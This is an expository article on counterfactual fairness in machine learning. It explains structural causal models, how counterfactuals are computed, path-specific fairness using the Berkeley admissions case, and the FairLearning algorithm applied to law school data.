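# Counterfactual fairness: the 2017 criterion and its extension from tables to networks and relational data

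## Background: fairness criteria and causal models

Under counterfactual fairness, an automated prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another demographic group, such as another race or sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed this criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), when machine-learning researchers already had several definitions of fairness, most of them statements about correlations. No data set shows what a person's data would have been in another group, so anyone applying the criterion needs a causal model to work that out.

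Lenders, employers, universities and courts use models that learn from past cases. If people discriminated in those cases, the models' predictions can reproduce the discrimination without anyone intending it. All these definitions respond to this problem.

A law school might want to predict how well applicants will do in their first year. Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, which forms a table with one row per student. Each row holds the student's race, sex, grade-point average from before law school, score on the entrance exam (the LSAT) and average grade in the first year of law school. Race and sex are the protected attributes, A, which are characteristics the decision should not depend on. Which characteristics belong in A is a legal and moral choice that has to be made before any of the mathematics. The earlier grades and LSAT score are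 the other features, X. The first-year average is the outcome, Y, and the school's prediction of it is Ŷ. A new applicant's row has A and X but no Y, so the school fits a predictor to former students' data and applies it to the new row.

Much of what matters about applicants, such as how much they actually know, is not recorded in any column. These unobserved factors are the background variables, U. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex bias the recorded earlier grades, exam score and first-year average. If so, the bias affects not only X but also Y, which the school is trying to predict.

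### The criteria available in 2017

The simplest criterion is fairness through unawareness, which requires only that the predictor not use A, so that Ŷ = f(X). However, other columns often carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these columns redundant encodings. A home address, for example, predicts race quite well in many places. Without A, the predictor also cannot correct for a group's disadvantages. If poor schooling has lowered one group's exam scores, an unaware predictor uses the lowered scores as they stand. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give an example in which ignoring group membership causes the error. In one group, families steer the most talented students towards engineering and the less talented towards finance, while families in the rest of the population do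 the reverse. An organisation that selects for economics in order to find talent will then pick the wrong members of the first group.

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness instead: similar people should receive similar treatment. Let M(x) be the probabilities with which a person x receives each possible decision, and let d(x, x′) be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. The requirement is

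D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people,

where D is a distance between probability distributions. With the most common choice of D, two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of admission.

This definition depends on the similarity metric d. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator or civil rights organisation would set it, but concede that justifying the availability of such a metric is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that this replaces the problem of defining fairness with the problem of defining a fair metric. The objection is strongest when past discrimination has shaped the features. If d simply compares exam scores, it places an able applicant from a bad school far from an equally able applicant from a good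 one. Dwork and colleagues mention that some colleges add points to the scores of disadvantaged students, and a regulator could build such an adjustment into d. But choosing how many points to add means estimating what the score would have been under better conditions, which is a causal question.

Demographic parity compares groups rather than pairs of people. It requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, which for a yes-or-no prediction and two groups means

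P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Parity constrains how many people in each group get a favourable prediction, but not which people. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) includes a small hiring sample in which the rate of favourable predictions is 0.33 for both men and women, yet some pairs of similar applicants receive different predictions. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that it can later point to their failure. Parity would also allow a school to equalise its admission rates and then rank the applicants within each group by a biased record.

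A second complaint is that parity excludes the perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, whenever Y is correlated with A. How serious this is depends on where the correlation comes from. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, raise the complaint for cases where the dependence between Y and A is unobjectionable. If the correlation results from discrimination, excluding Ŷ = Y may be desirable.

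Equality of opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares only those people whose outcome was in fact good:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

In lending, equality of opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. A perfect predictor always satisfies this criterion, which is attractive if Y is a fact such as repayment, but much less so if Y records somebody's judgement. Suppose a firm employed 100 capable men and 100 equally capable women, and its managers promoted 60 of the men and 20 of the women. If Y = 1 means "promoted", a predictor that reproduces this record exactly selects every promoted man and every promoted woman, so it satisfies equality of opportunity while recommending three men for each woman. Loftus and colleagues point out that equalised odds, a stricter version of the criterion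 that also compares the people whose outcome was bad, does not forbid a predictor from preserving a bias already present in Y.

Hardt and colleagues acknowledged a deeper limitation of their criterion. Like demographic parity, it uses only the joint distribution of the outcome, the attribute and the prediction. They constructed two imaginary worlds that share this distribution but differ in ways that seem to matter for fairness. Let the attribute A be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the outcome Y be 1 for borrowers who repay and −1 for those who default.

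- In one world, A influences repayment, and repayment tendencies show up in a feature X₂, such as the borrower's financial activity. The most accurate score is R = A + X₂, which adds or subtracts a point for group membership.
- In the other world, A influences wealth, X₃, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment. The most accurate score is R = X₃, which does not use group membership at all.

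Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that the two scores are statistically alike. In the lending world with X₂, group membership contributes 2A to the log-odds of repayment and financial activity contributes 2X₂, for a total of 2R. In the world with wealth, the log-odds are 2X₃, which also equals 2R. The scores also have the same distribution within each group. A score that looks like racial profiling and a score that merely reflects wealth therefore either both pass or both fail every such test. Even adding the features to the data does not help much without assumptions about which variable causes which.

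### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a way of saying that precisely. It is a triple (U, V, F). V is the set of observed variables, here A, X and possibly Y. U is the set of background variables, which no variable in V causes. F is a set of functions, one for each observed variable, that give its value in terms of its direct causes:

Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ).

Here paᵢ stands for the parents of Vᵢ, the other observed variables in its equation, and Uᵢ stands for the background variables in that equation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) lists the probability distribution P(U) as a fourth element, which any calculation with probabilities requires. All the randomness in the model comes from U, so once every background variable has a value, the equations determine everything else. A particular value of U can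 therefore stand for a particular individual.

Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, the equations in a causal model have a direction. If A is race and X is an exam score, we can rearrange X = 2A + U into A = (X − U)/2, but this does not mean that changing someone's exam score would change their race.

A model's causal graph is a diagram with an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes. In one of Kusner and colleagues' models of the law-school data, race, sex and an unobserved variable called knowledge each have an arrow to the earlier grades, the exam score and the first-year average. A variable's descendants are all the variables it causes, directly or through others, so the grades, exam score and average are descendants of race and sex, but knowledge is not. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and often a stronger one than including it. For example, someone who thinks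 that unequal schooling affects what applicants know would dispute the absence of an arrow from race to knowledge. Tang and colleagues point out that fairness researchers also generally assume that the graph has no cycles, which means that no variable can influence itself through others.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations alone. The idea is that someone outside the system sets the value, as an experimenter does when assigning treatments at random. This can give a very different answer from simply looking at the cases where X happens to equal x. Loftus and colleagues show the difference with three linear equations, which one can read as a story about exam tutoring. Let W be family wealth, X hours of tutoring and Y a grade, each measured as a deviation from the average:

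W = U_W, X = W + U_X, Y = X + W + U_Y.

Suppose the three background variables are independent, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0 and variance 1). Among students observed with X = 1, average wealth is 0.5, because richer families buy more tutoring, and so the average grade is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If a school instead gives every student one unit of tutoring, the equation for X becomes X = 1 and tutoring no longer reveals anything about wealth. Average wealth is then 0 and the average grade is 1. The extra half point in the observed data came from wealth, a common cause of tutoring and grades, which statisticians call a confounder. (A set of rules known as do-calculus determines when one can work out the result of an intervention from observed data.)

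### Computing a counterfactual

A counterfactual concerns one individual. It is the value X would have taken for this applicant had A been different, written X_{A←a}(U), where U stands for the applicant's background variables and a is the value to which A is set. Suppose the model is X = 2A + U, with A equal to 0 or 1, and an applicant has A = 1 and X = 4. The calculation takes three steps. The first infers U = 2 from the observed values, the second sets A to 0, and the third computes X = 2 from the new A and the same U.

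1. **Abduction.** Use the evidence to infer the background variables. Since 4 = 2 × 1 + U, this applicant has U = 2.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for A with the hypothetical value, A = 0.
3. **Prediction.** Solve the modified equations with the inferred background. X = 2 × 0 + 2 = 2.

Had this applicant belonged to the other group, the score would have been 2. This calculation holds U fixed, so a real applicant with A = 0 and the same score of 4 is the wrong comparison, because that person has U = 4, which differs from the first applicant's value.

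The evidence rarely determines U exactly. Suppose the school records only whether an applicant passed, the pass mark is 3, and U is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. If an applicant with A = 1 passed, then 2 + U must be at least 3. Abduction therefore gives a distribution instead of a single number, in which U is 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/3. After the action step the score is U, so the applicant passes only if U = 3, and the counterfactual probability of passing is 1/3.

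### Three kinds of causal question

The pass-or-fail model is enough to distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, calls the corresponding activities seeing, doing and imagining.

| Activity | Question | Quantity | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing | How often do applicants with A = 0 pass? | P(pass ∣ A = 0) | 1/4 |
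| Doing | How often would applicants pass if someone set A to 0 for all of them? | P(pass ∣ do(A = 0)) | 1/4 |
| Imagining | Would this applicant, who has A = 1 and passed, have passed with A = 0? | P(pass_{A←0} ∣ A = 1, pass) | 1/3 |

Unlike in the tutoring example, seeing and doing give the same figure here, but only because nothing in the model causes both A and the score. Imagining gives a higher figure because the applicant actually passed, which rules out U = 0.

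The rows form a hierarchy. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) explains that a model that can answer the counterfactual question can also answer the other two, but the reverse does not hold. No amount of observed data alone can establish what an intervention would do. Nor can an experiment establish what would have happened to someone, because nobody can rerun a drug trial on the same patients without the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data of one kind do not determine the answers to questions higher in the hierarchy.

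Two causal models can predict the same experimental results but give different answers about what would have happened to a particular person. Let U be a fair coin, 0 or 1. In one model, X = U whatever A is. In the other, X = U when A = 0 and X = 1 − U when A = 1. Under either model, an experimenter who sets A to 0 or to 1 sees X = 1 half the time, so no experiment on A can distinguish them. But for a person with A = 1 and X = 1, the first model implies that X would have been 1 had A been 0, and the second implies that it would have been 0.

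This threefold division is still standard. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) derives all three kinds of quantity from a structural causal model, and *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) addresses how to tell which kind a given quantity belongs to. Complaints of discrimination often belong to the third kind. A rejected applicant who asks whether she would have got the job had she been a man is asking about herself, not about the average woman. In Pearl's example, courts reason similarly when they hold a defendant responsible for an injury that would probably not have occurred but for the defendant's action.

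All the models above treat people as separate rows of a table, so each applicant's equations contain only their own attributes and background variables. Relational data also record how people are connected, such as by friendship or work. One person's features may depend on another person's A, and the connections may depend on A if people tend to befriend others like themselves. Deleting the column for A protects people even less in relational data, because their connections can reveal it. Dwork and colleagues cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends.

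## The definition and what it demands

Kusner and colleagues apply the three steps of abduction, action and prediction to the predictor itself. Under their Definition 5, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features X = x and attribute A = a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that A can take. The left side is the distribution of the prediction this person actually receives, because setting A to the value it already has changes nothing. The right side is the distribution of the prediction the same person would have received with A = a′.

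### Reading the definition term by term

Both sides condition on X = x and A = a. This is the evidence for the abduction step, and A is a necessary part of it. In the earlier model X = 2A + U, a score of 4 means U = 2 for an applicant with A = 1 but U = 4 for one with A = 0, so a school that ignores A cannot tell them apart. Silva (2024) explains in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the 2017 paper's four co-authors chose this form partly to make that point. They wanted a definition that openly allowed the use of A and made it central.

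Conditioning on a person's own data also keeps the comparison within that person, unlike a comparison of average effects. A fair predictor can therefore give different predictions to people with the same score. If the school predicts Ŷ = U, the two applicants with a score of 4 receive predictions of 2 and 4, but the predictor is fair because neither prediction would have changed if the applicant had belonged to a different group. Silva describes a similar pair of applicants with equal grades, one of whom has a disability that lowers grades. If the prediction rises with both the grades an applicant would have earned with the disability and the grades they would have earned without it, the applicant who has the disability ranks at least as high as the other.

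The subscript A←a′ means that A is set to a′ and every feature that A causes takes the value it would have had under a′. The predictor therefore receives X_{A←a′}(U) in place of x. Only variables that do not depend causally on A stay the same. If we kept X at x, every predictor that ignores A would pass, and the definition would be no stronger than fairness through unawareness.

The definition compares distributions because the evidence may leave U uncertain. The earlier applicant with A = 1 who passed the exam could have a U of 1, 2 or 3. A predictor that repeats the exam result always returns "pass" for this applicant in the actual world, but does so with probability only 1/3 in the world where A = 0, so it is unfair. A predictor equal to U has the same distribution in both worlds, so it is fair even though nobody knows this applicant's exact U.

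A stricter version requires the two predictions themselves to agree with probability 1, or "almost surely":

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) | X = x, A = a) = 1.

A predictor with randomness of its own can satisfy the weaker version without satisfying the stronger one. Suppose a school admits people by tossing a coin, with a separate toss in the counterfactual world. The chance of admission is 1/2 in both worlds, which satisfies Definition 5, but the two results disagree half the time. Kusner and colleagues preferred the weaker version, in part because they doubted that adding such randomness would be unfair. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) calls the requirement of identical predictions "strong counterfactual fairness".

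For most predictors, it makes no difference whether the definition requires the actual and counterfactual predictions to be equal or only to have the same distribution. Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that the two versions coincide when the predictor is a fixed function of the features being conditioned on. Conditioning on those features fixes the actual prediction at a single number, so the counterfactual prediction can have the same distribution only if it equals that number. The choice does matter in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), where abduction recovers only part of a person's background and the method redraws the rest for the counterfactual. The redrawn part represents outside disturbances, such as a distracting neighbour who affects a student's homework. Because these disturbances are redrawn, the two predictions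 will rarely be identical, so it makes sense to require only that their distributions match.

Definition 5 does not mention the outcome Y, so a predictor that gives everyone the same number is counterfactually fair, and so is a coin toss. Silva describes the criterion as a filter on the information a predictor may use, which leaves the designer free to use whatever passes through for accuracy or any other goal.

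### Which inputs are safe

Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper identifies inputs that always pass: Ŷ is counterfactually fair if it is a function of non-descendants of A.

To prove the lemma, let W be a non-descendant of A. The equation for W does not contain A, and neither do the equations for any of the variables that cause W, since otherwise W would be a descendant of A. Replacing the equation for A with A = a or A = a′ therefore does not change any equation that determines W. For any fixed U, W has the same value under both settings, and so does any function g(W). Both sides of Definition 5 use the same distribution of U, obtained by abduction, so g(W) has the same distribution on both sides. The background variables are also non-descendants of A, so the lemma covers any predictor of the form g(U).

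The converse is false, because a predictor can take a descendant of A as input and still be fair if the effect of A cancels out. Fawkes and Evans give an example that works with our usual equation. Let X = 2A + U, with U equal to 0 or 1, and let the predictor report only whether X is even. Changing A moves X by 2, which doesn't affect whether X is even, so the prediction stays the same.

Such cancellation is fragile, because if A moved X by 1 for even a few people, their predictions would change and the predictor would be unfair. Fawkes and Evans proved that in all but a measure-zero set of models with only discrete variables, the only fair functions of the recorded features are functions of non-descendants of A. If every recorded feature descends from A, the only fair functions in those models are constant. Every recorded feature in the law-school data does descend from A, if Kusner and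 colleagues are right about the biases in the data. A useful predictor then depends on assumptions about the equations that let the designer infer U.

### Red cars and arrests

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer that wants to predict each driver's accident rate, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. To put numbers on the story, let X measure how strongly a driver favours red, and let

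X = 2A + U, Y = 3U,

where A is a fair coin (0 or 1) independent of U, and U has mean 0 and variance 1. Consider a driver with A = 1 and U = 2, so that X = 4 and Y = 6. Had A been 0, this driver would have had X = 2 and the same accident rate.

Suppose the insurer drops A and fits a linear regression of Y on X alone. The slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 3, and the variance is 4 × 1/4 + 1 = 2, so the slope is 1.5. Since X has mean 1 and Y has mean 0, the fitted line is

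Ŷ = 1.5(X − 1).

The predictor predicts 4.5 for this driver, but would have predicted 1.5 had A been 0. The average predictions for the two groups differ by the same amount, at 1.5 for A = 1 and −1.5 for A = 0, although both groups have the same average accident rate.

Now let the insurer regress Y on both X and A. Since U = X − 2A, the fitted equation is

Ŷ = 3X − 6A,

which is just 3U. It predicts 3 × 4 − 6 = 6 for the driver as things are, and 3 × 2 − 0 = 6 had A been 0. The coefficient of −6 on A may look like special treatment for one group, but its effect is to subtract the part of X that comes from race and has nothing to do with driving. Dropping A created the unfairness, and it also made the predictions less accurate.

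This does not mean that including A is a general remedy. In a second example from the same paper, a city wants to predict crime in order to allocate police. X is now the neighbourhood where a resident lives, which depends on race because of segregated housing, and Y is the resident's arrest record. U covers the socioeconomic factors and policing practices that influence both where people live and how likely the police are to arrest them. Neighbourhoods with more police produce more arrests, so X now affects Y directly. With general coefficients, and arrests treated as a number,

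X = αA + βU, Y = γU + θX.

The first equation gives U = (X − αA)/β. Substituting this into the second makes Y an exact linear function of X and A, so a regression on both reproduces Y perfectly:

Ŷ = (γ/β + θ)X − (αγ/β)A.

To see how this prediction responds to race, put X = αa + βU back in for a person with A = a:

Ŷ = (γ + βθ)U + αθa.

The last term depends on a, so the predictor is unfair unless α or θ is zero. With the numbers from the insurance example and θ = 1, the prediction is 4U + 2a. A resident with A = 1 and U = 2 gets 10, but would have got 8 with A = 0. A predictor that uses only U can avoid this. The most accurate such predictor is 4U + 1, which gives this resident 9 whether A is 0 or 1.

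The supplement to the 2017 paper gives a different coefficient on U, γ − α²θv_A/(βv_U), where v_A and v_U are the variances of A and U. In our numerical case this equals 2, so the prediction would be 6 for a resident whose arrest figure is 10. The regression fits exactly, so this coefficient must be wrong. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, which depends only on the term αθa, and that term is correct.

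The two examples differ in whether A causes Y. A regression of Y on X and A reproduces whatever effects Y contains. In the insurer's data, Y contains only the effect of aggressive driving, while in the city's data it also contains an effect of segregation. The same failure occurs in the paper's third example, where a university predicts success after graduation and discrimination directly lowers that success, so Y = γU + ηA. The remedy, using U, also depends on the model. In the policing case, it is fair only if the policing practices included in U are independent of race, and many people would doubt that they are.

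### When the outcome itself is biased

In the policing example a perfect prediction, Ŷ = Y, is unfair. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about loans, where Y records whether a borrower defaults. Suppose qualified people get jobs unless a prejudiced employer rejects them because of their group, and suppose that missing out on a job makes default more likely. A qualified person rejected this way would have had a job, and a better chance of repaying, as a member of the other group. A lender who relies on an accurate forecast of default therefore carries the employer's prejudice into the loan decision. Equality of opportunity permits this, but under counterfactual fairness the lender must instead use the part of Y that A does not cause.

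The obvious objection is that the borrower is still more likely to default, whoever is to blame, and may end up in debt because of a loan that a bank with a more accurate forecast would have refused. Silva accepts that this is a better criticism than most, but replies that a bank need not base its decision on the fair prediction alone. It could screen out extreme cases with an ordinary forecast and rank the remaining applicants by the fair one. Silva also argues that society could share the cost of failure, for example through public or charitable funds or tax incentives for banks. This seems right, but the case for using the fair prediction in lending then depends partly on policies outside the predictor, without which the borrower carries the same risk as before.

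### Causes of the protected attribute

Lemma 1 allows a predictor to use any non-descendant of A, including the causes of A. If A is a person's race, their mother's race is a cause of A. A predictor that uses the mother's race is therefore counterfactually fair, although it comes close to using A itself. In the extreme case, the predictor uses the background variable in A's own equation. If that equation is A = U_A, the predictor Ŷ = U_A equals A for everyone and still satisfies Definition 5, because setting A from outside does not change U_A.

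Kusner and colleagues reply that the fault here lies in the choice of A. They say we should typically expect A to be closed under ancestral relationships, meaning that if a variable is protected, so are its causes. Several later writers read this as a requirement of the criterion. Silva says it never was one and that the passage came out of a discussion with reviewers of an earlier submission. In Silva's view, the definition takes A as given, and deciding what belongs in A is a value judgement that no automated procedure should make.

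There is a good argument for closure in many cases. In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a regulator who certifies a bank's lending software. They treat all ancestors of protected attributes as protected, because a proxy for A need not descend from A. For example, parents' religion is a good proxy for their child's religion, and so are other things the parents' religion influences. Once the parents' religion is in A, these other things become descendants of a protected attribute, and Lemma 1 no longer covers them. But closure would go too far as a universal rule. If A is a disability and age is one of its causes, closure would also protect age, and a pension provider could reasonably object.

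Researchers also disagree about what to call a prediction that shares a cause with A but does not depend on A, as in the graph A ← X → Ŷ. Some call this spurious discrimination, according to Loftus and colleagues, who do not consider it unfair themselves and say that anyone who does should add X to the protected attributes.

Closure does not help when the graph is wrong. Chockler and Halpern describe software that learns from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but the bank's model may treat the holidays as an input with no arrow from religion, so changing religion in the model does not change the holidays. The regulator therefore has to check separately whether the inputs carry information about protected attributes.

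### Acceptable paths and the Berkeley admissions

Definition 5 rules out every effect of A on the prediction, through any route. People sometimes regard one of the routes as legitimate, and the standard example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley. In autumn 1973, the university admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and about 35% of 4,321 female applicants (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). Within individual departments, however, the rates for men and women did not differ significantly. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

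Let A be sex, X the choice of department, and Ŷ the admission decision. If sex affects the decision only through the department, the graph is A → X → Ŷ. Suppose there are two departments. One admits 60% of its applicants and the other 20%, regardless of sex. If 80% of men but only 20% of women choose the easier one, the overall admission rates are 52% for men and 28% for women. To compute counterfactuals, we also need an equation for the choice. Let U_X be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose a man chooses the easier department if U_X is below 0.8 and a woman chooses it if U_X is below 0.2.

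A woman who applied to the harder department has a U_X of at least 0.2. If she had been a man, she would have chosen the easier department when U_X was below 0.8, which has probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Her chance of admission would have been 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, compared with 20% in reality. These admissions are therefore unfair by Definition 5, even though both departments ignore sex.

The supplement to the 2017 paper offers an alternative for people who find the choice of department acceptable. The analyst lists the paths from A to the outcome that are unfair. Let X_F be the features that lie on none of those paths, and x_F this person's actual values for them. The predictor satisfies path-dependent counterfactual fairness if

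P(Ŷ_{A←a, X_F←x_F}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′, X_F←x_F}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for all y and a′. The acceptable features now keep their actual values while A changes. If only the direct path from sex to admission is unfair, the comparison is between this woman and herself as a man who applied to the same department. Her chance is 20% either way, so the admissions are fair. If every feature lies on an unfair path, X_F is empty and the condition is Definition 5 again.

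A single feature can carry both acceptable and unacceptable effects. Loftus and colleagues add a source of funding to the example. Funding depends on the department and also directly on sex, and they accept the department's influence but not the direct influence of sex. The counterfactual for a woman therefore keeps her department fixed and recomputes her funding as if she were a man. If funding is X₁ = X₂ − 2A + U₁, where X₂ is the department's usual level and A = 1 for women, then a woman with X₂ = 6 and X₁ = 5 has U₁ = 1, and as a man in the same department she would have received 7. A predictor may use the average of 5 and 7, because that average is the same whichever sex she is.

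*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) gives a general rule for such calculations. The rule works backwards from the outcome, giving A its changed value along the chosen paths and its baseline value along all others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) uses the person's actual group as the baseline, and the condition becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness when the chosen paths include every path from A to the decision.

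Chockler and Halpern show that accepting a path can make the condition harder to satisfy. In their example, women have low salaries and low impulsivity, men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and a bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. Everyone gets a loan, so changing an applicant's sex makes no difference. If the regulator accepts salary as a legitimate factor, however, salary is fixed at its actual value. A woman who became a man would then keep her low salary but acquire high impulsivity, and the bank would refuse her, which makes the system unfair. The system still satisfies Definition 5 because that definition concerns the total effect of A, in which the opposite effects through salary and impulsivity cancel.

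Even when everyone agrees on which paths are acceptable, the data may not show whether a process was fair. Bhadane and colleagues show that if department and admission have no hidden common cause, the path-dependent condition at Berkeley can be tested by checking whether admission is independent of sex within each department. But there may well be such a cause. Technical skill, for instance, could affect both where people apply and whether they get in, which would make the men and women within one department not comparable. If a hidden common cause is possible, the condition implies only a set of inequalities. For each department, take the share of all men who applied there and got in, and add the share of all women who applied there and did not get in. The total must be at most 1, and the same must hold with the sexes exchanged.

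Records from the six largest departments satisfied these inequalities in all one million simulated draws, and Bhadane and colleagues concluded that the fairness of the admissions is undecidable from the available data. The test is also weak, because a total can exceed 1 only if a single department attracts more than half of all the men or more than half of all the women. With applicants spread over six departments, the data could hardly have violated the inequalities, however the departments treated women.

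Deciding which paths are acceptable is a different kind of problem, because no amount of data could settle it. Kusner and colleagues treat the choice of department as an exercise of free will that overrides any cultural influences behind it. A year later, Loftus and colleagues called this a judgement call. They quoted a remark from the original 1975 analysis of the Berkeley data that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields, although that analysis found no bias in the admissions decisions. Someone who gives weight to the remark could accept every fact about the admissions and still consider the path through department choice unfair.

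Chockler and Halpern assign the decision to their regulator. A bank that wants to use salary would have to show a business necessity, as American law already requires of practices that put one group at a disadvantage. They expect disputes, for example over a state government that prefers to hire budget analysts from prestigious universities because their graduates have done best in the past, a preference that disproportionately excludes African-American applicants. It is far from obvious whether university rank should be an acceptable factor, and they think a regulator who accepted it might face a challenge in court.

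## Building a predictor that meets the criterion

Under Lemma 1, a predictor is fair if it uses only background variables and other non-descendants of A. To apply the lemma, a school has to infer each applicant's background variables, which nobody records, and then find a function of them that predicts grades well. Kusner and colleagues' FairLearning algorithm does both.

### FairLearning line by line

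The FairLearning algorithm starts from training data, with a row (a, x, y) for each former student, and a causal model M that gives the distribution of U for any combination of x and a. It takes this model as given and does not check it. The designer also picks a type of predictor g_θ(U, X_N), such as a regression or a neural network, where X_N stands for the recorded features that do not descend from A and θ for the numbers that training adjusts. Kusner and colleagues set out the procedure as follows.

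1. For each former student, draw m values of U from P_M(U | x, a). This is the abduction step. If no formula gives the distribution, a simulation method called Markov chain Monte Carlo can approximate the draws.
2. Replace the student's row with m copies, each containing one of the sampled values of U.
3. Choose the θ that minimises the total loss, such as the squared difference between y and g_θ(u, x_N), over all the copies.
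4. For a new applicant, report the average of g_θ(U, x_N) over the distribution of U given that applicant's own x and a.

In the earlier pass-or-fail example, an applicant with A = 1 who passed has a U of 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/3. If the best predictor found in training is g(U) = U, the school reports the average of these three values, which is 2.

The school uses the protected attribute only to infer U. This is why the two earlier applicants who both scored 4 have different values of U, 2 and 4. Kusner and colleagues contrast their algorithm with the variational fair autoencoder, an earlier method that pushes the inferred factors to be similar for people in different groups who have the same features. That method would move the two applicants' values closer together, which is unnecessary if the causal model is right, because the model implies that they differ.

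The first step infers U without the outcome Y, the first-year grade, because a new applicant doesn't have one yet. Former students' grades would help to estimate their U, but a predictor trained on those estimates would rely on information the school doesn't have when it needs the prediction. A designer may still use the grades to fit the causal model itself.

The averaging in the last step weakens the fairness guarantee. Lemma 1 covers g(U), which depends on the true U, but the school reports a number calculated from the applicant's record, which can change with group membership. If the applicant in the example had belonged to the other group (A = 0), the score would have been just U, so the applicant would have passed if U is 3 and failed if U is 1 or 2. After a pass, the school would have inferred that U is 3 and predicted 3. After a fail, it would have considered 0, 1 and 2 equally likely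 and predicted 1. The actual prediction is 2, so the reported number would have changed in every case, even though the school followed the algorithm. Holding the school's beliefs about U fixed in both worlds avoids this, but then the comparison no longer describes what the school would have done. The problem does not arise when the record determines U.

### Three levels of assumption

How much a designer can infer about U depends on how much they are willing to assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

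At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded features that do not descend from A. The designer needs to know which features A affects but does not need any equations. This is the safest option, but it is often useless because race and sex affect so much of what institutions record.

At Level 2, the designer adds hidden variables that influence the recorded ones with some randomness. Biased features can then be used as evidence about the hidden variables. For example, a school cannot put an exam score that race affects directly into the predictor, but it can use the score to infer knowledge and use the inferred knowledge as an input. However, the designer has to decide how many hidden variables there are, what they influence and what form the equations take. Designers usually also assume that the hidden variables are independent of A, so they have the same distribution in every group. Under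 this assumption, any average difference between groups in the recorded scores must come from the effect of A on the scores.

At Level 3, each variable is a deterministic function of its parents plus an error, V = f(parents of V) + ε. The designer can subtract f(parents of V) from V and use the error ε as an input. For example, if a score is X = 2A + U and U averages 0, the mean score is 2 in one group and 0 in the other, and subtracting the group's mean from a person's score gives U exactly. This requires no sampling. The predictor keeps everything in the score that A does not explain, including diligence, exam skill and luck, whereas a Level 2 model with a single hidden variable keeps only what that variable captures.

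Level 3 predictors may be unfair if A does more than shift everyone's score by the same amount. Suppose the true equation is X = 2A + (1 + A)U, so that scores are more spread out in the group with A = 1. Someone with U = 1 then has a residual of 2 if A = 1 but would have had 1 if A = 0, so a predictor that uses the residual is unfair. A careful analyst would notice the unequal spread. But if X = U when A = 0 and X = 2 − U when A = 1, with U symmetric around 0, the data look exactly as they would under the additive model, even though the same person's residual changes sign when A changes. This extreme case is unlikely in practice, but milder changes of rank are plausible, for example if discrimination hurts a group's most able members more than the rest.

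Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and that a model which has passed the available tests remains a conjecture, open to revision if someone later measures a previously hidden variable. Researchers continue to use the additive assumption because it makes the calculation simple. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) relies on it for repeated decisions, such as which patients at risk of opioid misuse should get a live call from a counsellor each week.

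### The law school study

The main test in the 2017 paper uses the survey of American law students. Kusner and colleagues trained their predictors on 80% of the students and tested them on the other 20%. They believed that race and sex both bias the earlier grades (GPA), the LSAT score and the first-year average (FYA), so they had no features to use at Level 1.

For Level 2, they postulated one hidden variable, the student's knowledge K, which plays the part of U. Let R be race and S sex. The equations are

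K ~ N(0, 1)

GPA ~ N(b₁ + c₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + c₂K + r₂R + s₂S))

FYA ~ N(c₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1).

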